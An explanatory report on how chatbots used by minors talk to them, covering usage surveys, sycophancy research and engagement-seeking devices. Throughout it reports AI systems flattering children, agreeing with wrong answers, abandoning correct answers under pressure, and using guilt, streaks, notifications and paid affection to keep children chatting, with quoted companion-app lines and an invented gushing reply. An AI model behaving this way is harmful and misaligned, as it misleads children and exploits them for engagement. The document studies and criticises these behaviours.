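# Flattery, personal questions and playful style in chatbots that talk with children

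## Which chatbots minors use, and what shapes the way they talk

A chatbot is a program that converses with a person, usually in text and sometimes by voice. Older chatbots followed a script and picked from answers a developer had written. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the popular ones have composed a new reply each time, so the same program can discuss fractions, a quarrel with a friend or an imaginary dragon. Most minors (people under 18) now use a chatbot, mainly for schoolwork, information and fun. A smaller number use one for company.

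Internet Matters' *Me, myself and AI* (2025) pointed out that much of the research on young people and chatbots deals with the content chatbots produce, such as false facts or sexual material. How chatbots talk has had less attention. They often praise or agree with a user when the facts do not warrant it, which researchers call sycophancy. They often end a reply with a continuation cue, a phrase or question that invites another message. Some ask probing questions, which concern the user's personal life and are not needed to answer the request. Many write in a playful or affectionate voice, with emoji and exclamation marks. Adults encounter these habits too, but children under 13 have less experience to judge them by.

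### Where the tone comes from

Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a program that calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It adds that piece and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. To build a model, a developer runs it over enormous quantities of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The resulting model has no fixed style and continues whatever text it is given in a similar style, whether that text is a legal contract or a teenager's forum post.

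Further training gives the model a default voice, typically polite, willing to help and fairly cheerful. Developers fine-tune the model by training it a little more on examples chosen for a particular purpose. Internet Matters mentions homework help, emotional support and customer service. Developers also collect ratings of competing replies and train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer.

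A company that builds a product on the model then adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation that the user does not normally see. The model processes these instructions together with the user's message. The same model will answer the same arithmetic question quite differently if its system prompt is "give short, neutral answers and ask no questions" than if it is "you are a bubbly best friend who loves emoji". A company can therefore change a chatbot's tone quickly and cheaply by rewriting the system prompt, without any training.

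Many system prompts give the chatbot a persona, with a name, a temperament and perhaps a life story. On some products, users help create it. Replika, an app that offers a digital companion, lets users choose an avatar, a voice, personality traits and a conversation style, and on Character.AI users have built chatbots based on fictional or real people. So the minor, or a stranger who made the character, may have chosen part of the chatbot's tone. The tone also depends on the conversation, because a model bases each reply on the whole exchange so far and, on products with a memory feature, on notes from earlier chats. A child who writes in emoji is therefore likely to get emoji back.

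A reader usually cannot tell which of these layers produced a gushing reply. The layer affects how easily the problem can be fixed, because a company can edit a prompt in an afternoon, but a habit from training may persist under any prompt.

### The kinds of product

General assistants are chatbots that companies sell to the general public for many tasks. Familiar examples are ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Copilot (Microsoft) and Claude (Anthropic). Others are built into apps that minors already have, such as My AI in Snapchat. Age rules vary. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI required users to be at least 13 and Anthropic at least 18.

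Some general assistants have a teenage mode. OpenAI launched its version in August 2026. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, it combines settings, prompts, interface features and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as "sensitive"), and is not a separate model.

Companion apps, such as Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and Chai, are chatbots that companies sell as a friend, partner or character to talk with. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) described their ready-made and user-made characters as having distinct personalities and a strong tendency to affirm the user. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) illustrated their voice with sample lines such as "I'm right here - 24/7, ready to hang out", and concluded that they are designed for "attachment rather than efficiency".

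Companion apps have differed on whether minors may use them. Some set a minimum age of 18 but took the user's word for it. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) described Character.AI as explicitly marketed to children as young as 13. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reports that Character.AI has since removed the chat function from its under-18 version. The regulator questioned four companion providers from October 2025 and found that none had robust age verification.

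Other developers build for minors from the start. Most of these products are tutors, such as Khanmigo from the education charity Khan Academy, and they reach pupils through school as well as at home. Schools also allow general assistants. A teacher may recommend one for vocabulary practice, and the pupil may then be able to use the same account for role-play or personal conversation in the evening. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) raised this problem with schools in mind.

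Talking toys are chatbots built into a soft animal or a small robot. A microphone picks up the child's speech, software converts it to text and sends it over the internet to a language model, and a speaker plays the reply. The manufacturer chooses the persona. Children who cannot yet read or type can use these toys, but hardly any other chatbots.

Tutors, toys and teenage modes are made for minors, but the chatbots that minors use most are general assistants made for a much wider public.

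### How many minors use them, and for what

The latest British figures come from *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom. It surveyed 2,004 minors aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026, and found that 81% of minors had used a chatbot in the previous six months, against 64% of adults. Published accounts differ on which ages the 81% covers. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives 11 to 17, while Children of the Digital Age gives 8 to 17 and limits the figure to minors who use the internet.

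Among the young users, 35% chatted daily. About 53% used chatbots for schoolwork, and 9% of users aged 8 to 17 used them for company or someone to talk to. The news site bdnews24 (2026), reporting on the survey in Bangla, adds that 54% asked questions or explored their interests, and that just over a third of those aged 13 to 17 had role-played with a chatbot. Role-play included asking the chatbot to act like a person.

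Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 minors aged 9 to 17 in the United States. Two-thirds (67%) had used a chatbot, and the share rose with age, from 58% of those aged 9 to 12 to 77% of those aged 16 and 17. The 58% is striking because OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, which respondents most often named as their main AI product (40%, compared with 24% for Google's products combined). Of all respondents, 38% had used an AI learning tool such as Khanmigo.

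Common Sense Media, a research and advocacy group for families, also asked what the young people did with AI. Its question covered all AI, including the summaries at the top of search results, so the answers are not about chatbots alone. Of those who used any AI:

- 89% had used it for entertainment and 85% for schoolwork
- 57% had asked about their health or body
- 40% had practised conversations or social skills
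- 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems, including 29% of those aged 9 to 12.

Ofcom's 9% is for using chatbots for company and Common Sense Media's 37% is for discussing feelings with them, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A girl who asks ChatGPT why her friend has stopped speaking to her has discussed a personal problem, but she may well not think of it as seeking company. Doing this once also doesn't make a chatbot her usual confidant. When Common Sense Media asked respondents whom they would go to first about feelings, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

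Age affects why children use chatbots as well as how much they use them. In Australia, eSafety's *From homework to heartache* reported that younger respondents tended to use them for entertainment, curiosity and chatting, while teenagers increasingly wanted advice about their lives and health. The British, American and Australian surveys included no children under eight, so these figures leave out the youngest users of talking toys.

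### Why figures for "companion" use run from 8% to 72%

In July 2025 Common Sense Media published a much-quoted result under the headline *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). Less than a year later, the Australian regulator's survey put companion use at 8%. Country and age range explain some of the gap, but differences in how the surveys defined companions explain far more.

The American figure of 72% comes from Robb and Mann, who surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. They described AI companions to respondents as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with", whether to chat about your day or to talk through feelings. Their examples were Character.AI and Replika, but they added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too. Homework helpers did not count. Under this wording, a boy who had once told ChatGPT about his day could correctly answer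 yes. *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot* (Klein, 2025) reports that Robb suspected some respondents had counted any use of ChatGPT, though he thought the true number was still likely to be large.

In *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) asked 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 which products they had ever used, then sorted the products themselves by how each company marketed them. They found that 78% had used an assistant and 8% a companion, with Character.AI at 5%. The figures are self-reported by an online panel, and the researchers warned that respondents might under-report companions out of embarrassment or to hide them from a parent.

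| Survey | Group | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, 10–17 | Ever used a product marketed as a companion | 8% |
| Ofcom | UK chatbot users, 8–17 | Used a chatbot for company or someone to talk to | 9% |
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | Use or view an AI companion as a friend or best friend | 9% |
| Pew Research Center | US, 13–17 | Used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
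| Pew Research Center | US, 13–17 | Used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | Ever used an "AI companion", broadly defined | 72% |

Robb and Mann's follow-up answers bring their survey close to the rest. Only 9% of their respondents regarded a companion as a friend, and 46% described it as a tool or program. The low figures for companions don't cover the whole issue, because minors also have personal conversations with general assistants. Half of the Australians who had used a general assistant had used it for a personal or social purpose. They made up about 39% of everyone in the survey, nearly five times the share who had ever opened a companion app. The category is loose, since it includes questions about physical health, but 22% of those who had used either kind of chatbot had talked about their feelings or challenges, and 17% had simply chatted or "hung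 out" with it. Most personal conversation between minors and chatbots probably happens on products that aren't sold as friends, so the default voice of a general assistant matters at least as much as the persona of a companion app.

### The four behaviours in one reply

Suppose a ten-year-old tells a chatbot that 7 × 8 is 54 and asks whether that is right. The following reply is invented, but everything in it is ordinary.

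> Wow, what a brilliant answer, you're a maths genius! 🤩 It's actually 56, but you were sooo close!! Who helps you with your homework at home? Want to hear my secret trick for the 7 times table? 🚀✨

- **Unwarranted praise (sycophancy):** "what a brilliant answer" and "you're a maths genius". The answer was wrong, and one sum is no evidence of genius in any case.
- **Probing question:** "Who helps you with your homework at home?" Checking a multiplication does not require any knowledge of the child's household.
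- **Continuation cue:** "Want to hear my secret trick for the 7 times table?" The trick could have gone into the reply. Holding it back gives the child a reason to send another message.
- **Playful styling:** the emoji, the doubled exclamation mark and the stretched "sooo".

A plainer reply would be "Not quite, it's 56. You can check it by starting from 7 × 7, which is 49, and adding one more 7." This corrects the mistake and shows the child how to check the answer, and the child can stop there. It is also less fun to read, and a ten-year-old who dislikes maths might give up sooner. A kind teacher might well also say "so close!" or, for a good reason, ask who helps at home.

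## Sycophancy: praise and agreement a child has not earned

A reply is sycophantic when it agrees with, praises or validates the user more than the facts or the user's conduct warrant. A chatbot that confirms a child's answer of 56 for 7 × 8 is not being sycophantic, because the answer is correct. Judging whether a reply is sycophantic therefore requires a standard from outside the conversation, such as the multiplication table or, for a quarrel, what a fair-minded person would think after hearing both sides.

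The word "sycophancy" normally implies a motive, because human flatterers want something. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a chatbot has no such motive, and that its agreement comes from training data and design choices. For chatbots, the term describes only a pattern in their replies.

### Four definitions in use

Researchers use the word for at least four patterns, which is one reason their figures are hard to compare.

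- Agreeing with a false claim. A child writes that whales are fish, and the chatbot says yes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, build their mathematics on this definition, and include claims that the user only implies.
- Endorsing conduct. A girl describes leaving a classmate out of a game, and the chatbot tells her she did what was right for her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy, and extend it to affirming the user's outlook and self-image.
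- Accepting the user's framing. A boy asks how to cope with his unfair brother and gets five tips for coping with unfair brothers. Nothing in the reply is false, but it treats the brother's unfairness as settled.
- Active affirmation. The chatbot supports whatever the user thinks, and the reasoning behind it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, chose this version so that they could compare it with a chatbot that takes no side.

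False claims are the easiest to check, but testing only for them misses much of the sycophancy in personal conversation. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you". This reply flatters the user even though it contradicts what the user said.

Defining sycophancy as active affirmation has the opposite problem, because it also covers support for a child who is right, such as a bullied child who thinks the bullies are behaving badly. Experiments that use this definition measure how affirmation affects people, whether or not they earned it.

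Framing is the hardest to measure. In a preprint with the same title as their *Science* paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that human annotators could reliably tell open endorsement from open criticism, but not quiet endorsement from neutrality, so the main figures leave out the last two categories.

Praise and agreement can also occur separately. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) scores them on separate nine-point scales across 30 tasks. A reply that calls a child a maths genius while correcting the child's sum would score high for flattery and low for agreement.

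### A wrong sum, a poor drawing and a quarrel

Suppose a chatbot tells a child that 7 × 8 is 56, and the child writes back, "But my notes say 54. Please don't tell me I'm wrong." Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested chatbots under this kind of pressure in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*. A simulated student defended 360 common misconceptions from six school and university subjects, with varying confidence. For each one, the student used advanced jargon, appealed to notes or a teacher, or pleaded to be spared embarrassment. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 backed down more often under appeals to authority and feelings than under jargon, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often backed down under jargon.

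Kasneci and Kasneci want a tutor to stay "kind-but-correct". Encouragement such as "You're close, and you got 7 × 7 right" easily meets that standard because it is both warm and true. Simplification also meets it, as long as the simple version is accurate. If a six-year-old says that a whale is a fish, the tutor can tell them that it lives in the sea like a fish but breathes air as we do. This leaves out nearly all the zoology but doesn't confirm the child's mistake.

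Blunt correction makes some learners give up, and Kasneci and Kasneci accept that tact and hedging can be good teaching. They object only when the tutor blurs or drops a correction that it had reason to make. A gentle correction can look much like gently giving in to the learner's mistake, so they report how often two judges disagreed about the same reply.

A drawing has no correct answer, but one workable test of praise for it is whether the praise would change if the picture were different. Suppose a seven-year-old uploads a picture of a horse whose legs all come out of one end, and asks what the chatbot thinks. "You've given it a really long mane, and it looks as if it's running" is encouragement, provided that the mane is long and the horse does seem to run. "Amazing, you're a real artist!" fails the test because it would fit any drawing.

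What the child wants to know also matters. Saying nothing about the horse's legs is ordinary tact when a child is just showing off a picture, but it misleads a child who asks how to make the horse look real or whether to enter the picture in a competition. Du and colleagues observe that people often flatter this way, by leaving out faults without saying anything false.

In the third case, a boy has passed on a friend's secret and the friend has stopped speaking to him. The reply "It hurts when a friend won't talk to you" acknowledges his feelings, while "You only told one person, she's overreacting" defends what he did. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction. Under its instructions for grading replies, validating feelings or character does not by itself count as affirming the action, but taking the user's side in a conflict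 does. This rule is a little too lenient here, since it allows "you're so brave", and a boy who has betrayed a secret has not obviously earned that praise either.

Professionals disagree about how long to validate a person's feelings before challenging their thinking. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) asked mental health experts about agreement with a client. One thought it helped because the situation sometimes calls for validation. Several said that constant agreement gets in the way because it never challenges the client's thinking, and some thought the challenge should come later in the conversation. A chatbot could follow that order with the boy by starting with how he feels and then asking how his friend might feel, but the reply becomes sycophantic if it never gets to the friend.

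Quarrels are also hard because the chatbot has only one side of the story. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) offers a model reply to a teenager whose best friend "gets jealous when I talk to other friends". The reply is calm, claims no feelings, suggests a fair-sounding script and mentions a trusted adult. But the script has the teenager ask the friend not to control whom she talks to, which treats the teenager's account of the friend as accurate. A chatbot can therefore avoid gushing and still agree with a child in this way.

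### How training on preferences produces it

In the standard method, developers use raters' choices between pairs of replies to train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to the replies raters would choose. They then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

A slight taste for agreement among the raters can grow a great deal along the way. The standard pairwise model, called Bradley–Terry, assumes that the chance of raters preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

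P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters pick an agreeable reply over a correcting one 55% of the time, the agreeable reply's reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

In the idealised version of the last stage of training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the odds of an agreeable reply are multiplied by e^(0.2β), where β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The odds rise by a factor of 1.22 when β is 1 and by a factor of 7.4 when β is 10. The table shows the results for three starting points. The values of β are illustrative, and the calculations assume that every agreeable reply scores exactly 0.2 more than every correcting one.

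| Share of agreeable replies before this training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 5 | After, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 20% | 23% | 40% | 65% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 7% |

Ratings from people who were almost indifferent can thus train a chatbot to agree nearly nine times in ten. In the bottom row, the model almost never accepts 54 as the answer to 7 × 8, so training has little agreement to amplify. Questions about a drawing or a quarrel have no comparably fixed answer, so this mechanism should cause more sycophancy there than in arithmetic.

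In practice, reward models do not always score agreement above correction. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies to each question, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

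Raters may reward agreement because they like replies that sound supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Few adult raters think that 7 × 8 is 54, so shared error probably matters little for primary-school maths. The preference for supportive replies could matter more when the user is a child. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) argues that adult annotators, who like low friction and emotional validation, set the reward for systems that young people then use. This is an argument about incentives, and testing it would require comparing how adults rate replies to children with how they rate replies to other adults.

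Preference training is only part of the cause. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, from the raw model to the finished release. Every raw model already leaned towards an answer suggested in the question. Later training added capitulation, in which the model gives a correct answer and then drops it when the user objects. If the objection named another answer, most of the finished models gave up high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones. For a child who keeps insisting on 54, the model's initial certainty may therefore offer less protection in the second reply than in the first.

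Training a chatbot to sound warmer can make sycophancy worse. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user's message stated a belief.

### Why it usually needs a stated view

Du and colleagues describe sycophancy in chatbots as "predominantly reactive". A chatbot mostly sides with an opinion, interpretation or feeling that the user has already revealed, whereas a skilled human flatterer steers the conversation towards something to admire. For example, a chatbot has nothing to agree with when a child asks "What is 7 × 8?", but it could agree with a wrong answer when the child says "I think it's 54, is that right?"

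*Sweet Talkers* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, notes that even a user's weakly expressed beliefs pull answers towards agreement, and that asking "Are you sure?" can make models change their response 46% of the time. In a simulated classroom, *Check My Work?* (2025) found that a student's mention of an answer could shift the accuracy of a very small model, GPT-4.1-nano, by as much as 15%, raising it if the answer was right and lowering it if it was wrong. The larger GPT-4.1 switched to the student's suggestion on 6% of all questions. Both models are now old, but checking a guess with a chatbot is surely common among pupils.

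Praise is a partial exception, since a chatbot can open any reply with "Great question!" The view can also come from an earlier conversation. Researchers at Penn State and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected two weeks of everyday chats from 38 people and tested how five models responded with that history. According to Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, the history made four of the five more agreeable, and a short stored profile of the user had the largest effect. The underlying paper, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), counted a reply to a request for personal advice as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

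A chatbot with memory may already have a child's opinions stored when a conversation begins, and one that asks about friends and family will collect more of them.

### What agreement did to adults in a quarrel

The best-known evidence on effects is the paper that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They began by measuring 11 models on three sets of material:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer written by a person
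- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases in which the community had decided that they had
- 6,560 statements about harmful or dubious actions, such as lying about having posted some documents.

On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the dubious actions. One Reddit poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", whereas people judged that visitors should take their rubbish home.

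The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design and a ratio to zero can't be calculated. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, which would put the models at about 87%. However, that rate covers only replies that openly took a side, and the typical model did so on fewer than a third of the advice questions. According to the preprint, the tests ran from March to August 2025, and the newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5, so the figures describe an earlier generation of chatbots.

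Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, with a mean age of 38. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where most people would blame them, and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants described a real quarrel of their own to a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

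After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or put things right. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where people rated themselves 43 to 62% more in the right and were 21 to 28% less willing to make amends. Participants also wrote to the other person. Of those who had talked to the disapproving version, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others.

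People nonetheless liked the flattering version better. They trusted it 6 to 9% more, depending on the measure, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. People felt equally in the right whether the replies were warm and chatty or neutral and machine-like, so the content of the agreement swayed them. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants judged the flattering and non-flattering versions equally objective.

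The main weakness is that the comparison was between a chatbot that backed the user and one that condemned the user, with no neutral version, so some of the gap may come from being told off. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. Most of the outcomes are also intentions rather than actions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed behaviour when participants had a real incentive, so people who say they are unwilling to apologise may still do so.

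### Whether other people come to seem harder work

Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, addressed the missing comparison. Between January and April 2026, they ran five studies with 3,075 adults in the United States, all using GPT-4o. Their neutral chatbot gave several perspectives without taking a side, and a second pass over its replies removed any remaining validation.

The finding about effort comes from a study of 592 people. Each described a personal problem, discussed it with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, and then imagined taking it to a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand. The difference was small, at 0.18 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the sycophantic group would expect more effort about 55% of the time. The sycophantic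 group also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26 standard deviations).

This was a forecast after one conversation, and nobody went on to have the talk with the friend. A longer study assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about things they were doing that may have been unwise. By the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They were also almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

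The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, felt about as well understood by them, and was no less humble about its own opinions. In a further study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. These findings are hard to square with the *Science* results. The two sets of outcomes are not identical, but the difference suggests that the disapproving chatbot accounted for part of the earlier effect.

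When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who preferred it mostly said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a style is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

### How much carries over to minors

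Every participant in these experiments was an adult. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned minors to either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot and compared the outcomes. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (August 2025) listed, among its open questions for AI companies, what testing they had done on how sycophantic replies affect children and teenagers.

Some tests use material about minors, but they examine the chatbot's replies and not the effect on a child. The closest is *TD-DPO* (2026), which deals with therapy dialogues between a clinician and an autistic child. It defines sycophancy as affirming a clearly incorrect or inappropriate statement by the child. Sycophancy was common in its tests of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often together with praise for wrong answers.

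*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a much larger safety test focused on teenagers, ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and a simulated user aged 13 to 17. When the simulated teenager pushed back against a limit on diagnosis, medication, or drugs and alcohol, the rate at which chatbots failed to maintain it rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. Giving way under pressure is closely related to sycophancy, but the test does not score flattery or agreement separately. A prompt that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%.

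*Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) warns that the artificial "child" prompts used to simulate minors often read like an adult's. Mock and colleagues tried to limit this problem by having clinicians check how realistic their simulated teenager sounded, but an eight-year-old is harder to imitate.

There is good evidence that chatbots flatter minors. Minors mostly use the same general assistants as adults, the training that leads to flattery does not depend on the user's age, and the therapy dialogues show it directly. How often chatbots flatter minors is uncertain, because a teenage mode or a careful system prompt could lower the rate below that seen with adults.

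Minors probably also enjoy agreement and go back for more, though this hasn't been tested. However, Mock and colleagues cite earlier research in which teenagers named sycophantic replies as a risk.

The effect on apologies could be larger or smaller in children than in adults. It could be larger because a ten-year-old has less experience to weigh against a chatbot's judgment. But a teacher or parent often sees children's quarrels and will have a view about who should apologize, whereas most of the adults in the experiments had nobody in that role.

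The finding about effort and satisfaction is the hardest to extend from adults to minors. The effects in adults were small and were measured over three weeks at most. Those adults also already had partners and long-standing friends to compare with the chatbot. A child who is still learning how to make up with a friend might be more open to the chatbot's example, or might find the friend more fun than the chatbot.

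## Engagement-seeking: how a chatbot keeps a conversation going

Agreement can bring people back to a chatbot, but other habits can prolong the conversation more directly. A chatbot may end its answer with an offer, hold back something interesting until the next message, or express disappointment when the user says goodbye. Such behaviour is engagement-seeking if it makes another message or visit more likely and is not needed for the user's purpose.

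This definition covers what a phrase does but not why anyone put it there. A researcher could test whether a phrase fits the definition by removing it from half of a set of conversations, then comparing how many users in each half carried on and how many got what they came for. The developers' intent is much harder to prove, because the evidence would be in system prompts, training targets and internal test results, which companies seldom publish.

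Behavior that looks like engagement-seeking can have an innocent cause. Researchers at the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, told a toy robot called Miko 3 that they wanted to play with their friends, and it started a nursery-rhyme video. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) thought this could easily draw a child back in, but could not tell whether the manufacturer intended it to. The software might simply have reacted to the word "play".

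### Help, fun and teaching also make chats longer

A long conversation is not in itself a bad sign. A girl who wants to practise her 7 times table needs a dozen messages or more. A boy who spends an hour on a story about a dragon came for the story, so each new twist serves his purpose. But if he types that he has to go to dinner and the dragon begs him to stay, the plea no longer serves that purpose. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Companions Can Emotionally Manipulate Children* (2026) makes roughly this distinction between a character's sadness that is an ordinary part of a story and sadness that puts pressure on a child who is trying to close the app.

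A tutor's follow-up question is easy to confuse with engagement-seeking. Looking at what the child's next message would contain helps tell them apart. If a child thinks that 7 × 8 is 54, a tutor might ask, "What's 7 × 7? Now what if you add one more 7?" The child has to reply, but does the arithmetic in that reply and would learn less without the question. The child can answer "Want to hear my secret trick?" with just a "yes". A good tutor also lets the pupil stop. Children of the Digital Age does not count asking whether a pupil needs more help as manipulative, provided that the chatbot accepts the answer.

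In doubtful cases, one can ask whether the phrase would still be there if the operator (the company running the chatbot) gained nothing from another message. The question about 7 × 7 would still be there, but a phone alert saying that a cartoon character feels lonely almost certainly would not.

The test needs adjusting for phrases that a model has picked up from human conversation, since those might appear whether or not anyone profits. It is better to ask whether a designer with nothing to gain would keep such a phrase after noticing it. "Gain" should include more than money, because a charity that offers a free tutor may want high usage figures to show its funders. The test can sort examples, but it can't prove what a real operator intended, because it relies on imagining a different one.

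### Seven common devices

Two of the examples below are replies from real companion apps, taken from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The gems come from PIRG's toy tests, and the other examples are invented.

- Closing offers. "Would you like me to turn that into a quiz?"
- Teasers. "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing."
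- Guilt or sadness at a goodbye. "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"
- Claims of missing the user. "You're back! I've been thinking about you all day." A chatbot normally runs only when there is a message to answer, so it has not been thinking about anyone.
- Notifications. A phone shows "Luna is waiting for you 🥺" at bedtime.
- Streaks and daily rewards. A counter shows 23 days in a row and returns to zero if the child skips one. Miko 3 has a milder version, which gives a child "gems" for each day of play, to exchange for stickers.
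- Paid affection. "Luna wants to give you a hug. Unlock it for 50 coins."

Offers of further help at the end of a reply are the mildest way to keep a conversation going, and the hardest to judge. A child offered a quiz may learn for the first time that a chatbot can write one. There is more reason to call these offers engagement-seeking when the chatbot ends every reply with one, even the answer to a simple spelling question.

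Some of these devices are also stronger evidence of intention than others. A model can produce a sad goodbye that nobody planned, but someone has to build a streak counter, set a price for a hug and schedule an alert, so those are hard to explain as accidents.

### What one more message is worth

Small changes in how often users reply can have a large effect on the length of chats. Take one message from a child and the chatbot's answer as a turn. Suppose, as an invented example, that every answer has the same chance, p, of getting another message. All chats have a first turn, a share p of them have a second, p² have a third, and so on. The average number of turns is therefore:

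1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 / (1 − p)

If a child has an 80% chance of replying to each of a chatbot's answers, the average chat lasts 5 turns. If offers at the end of answers raise that chance to 85%, adding one reply for every 20 answers, the average chat lasts about 6.7 turns, a third longer. A parent reading any single chat would probably notice nothing odd.

| Chance that an answer gets another message | Average turns per chat | Chats longer than 20 turns |
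|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 36% |

The number of very long chats increases most. Raising the chance of continuing from 0.80 to 0.85 more than triples the share of chats that run past 20 turns. In real conversations that chance isn't fixed, since a child who has finished her homework will leave and one who is upset may not. But the example shows why an operator might care about a phrase that keeps a child chatting only one time in twenty.

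How much an operator cares about keeping a conversation going depends on how it earns money. De Freitas and colleagues report that companion apps rely on subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which bring in more from users who stay. They add that many of these apps have sessions as long as those of gaming platforms but lose many users over time, which makes the moment a user leaves commercially important.

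Operators can also have a financial reason not to prolong conversations. Each reply costs money to compute, so a subscriber who pays a flat fee and chats all night may bring in less profit than one who chats twice a week. An operator that relies on subscriptions wants users to renew, so extra messages are worth their cost only if they make renewal more likely. An operator that sells advertising, however, can earn money directly from each additional minute.

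### How the phrases get there

The simplest way for an operator to make a chatbot keep a conversation going is to write an instruction into the system prompt, such as "always end with a question" or "show that you are sad when the user leaves". The chatbot will then follow it in every conversation.

Optimisation can produce the same phrases without anyone asking for them. In preference training, raters may favour a reply that ends with an offer because the offer looks like extra help. An operator can also test two versions of a chatbot on different groups of users and keep whichever brings more of them back the next day. After many rounds, the version that remains may be rather clingy. To stop these phrases from coming back, the operator would have to change what it measures.

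*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* makes a related argument by analogy with recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people on social media. These systems treat likes, shares and watch time as signs that users value something. If chatbot developers applied the same logic, they would have an incentive to make chatbots more agreeable and friend-like, whether or not this was good for teenagers. The argument is plausible, but it is not evidence that any particular company applies this logic.

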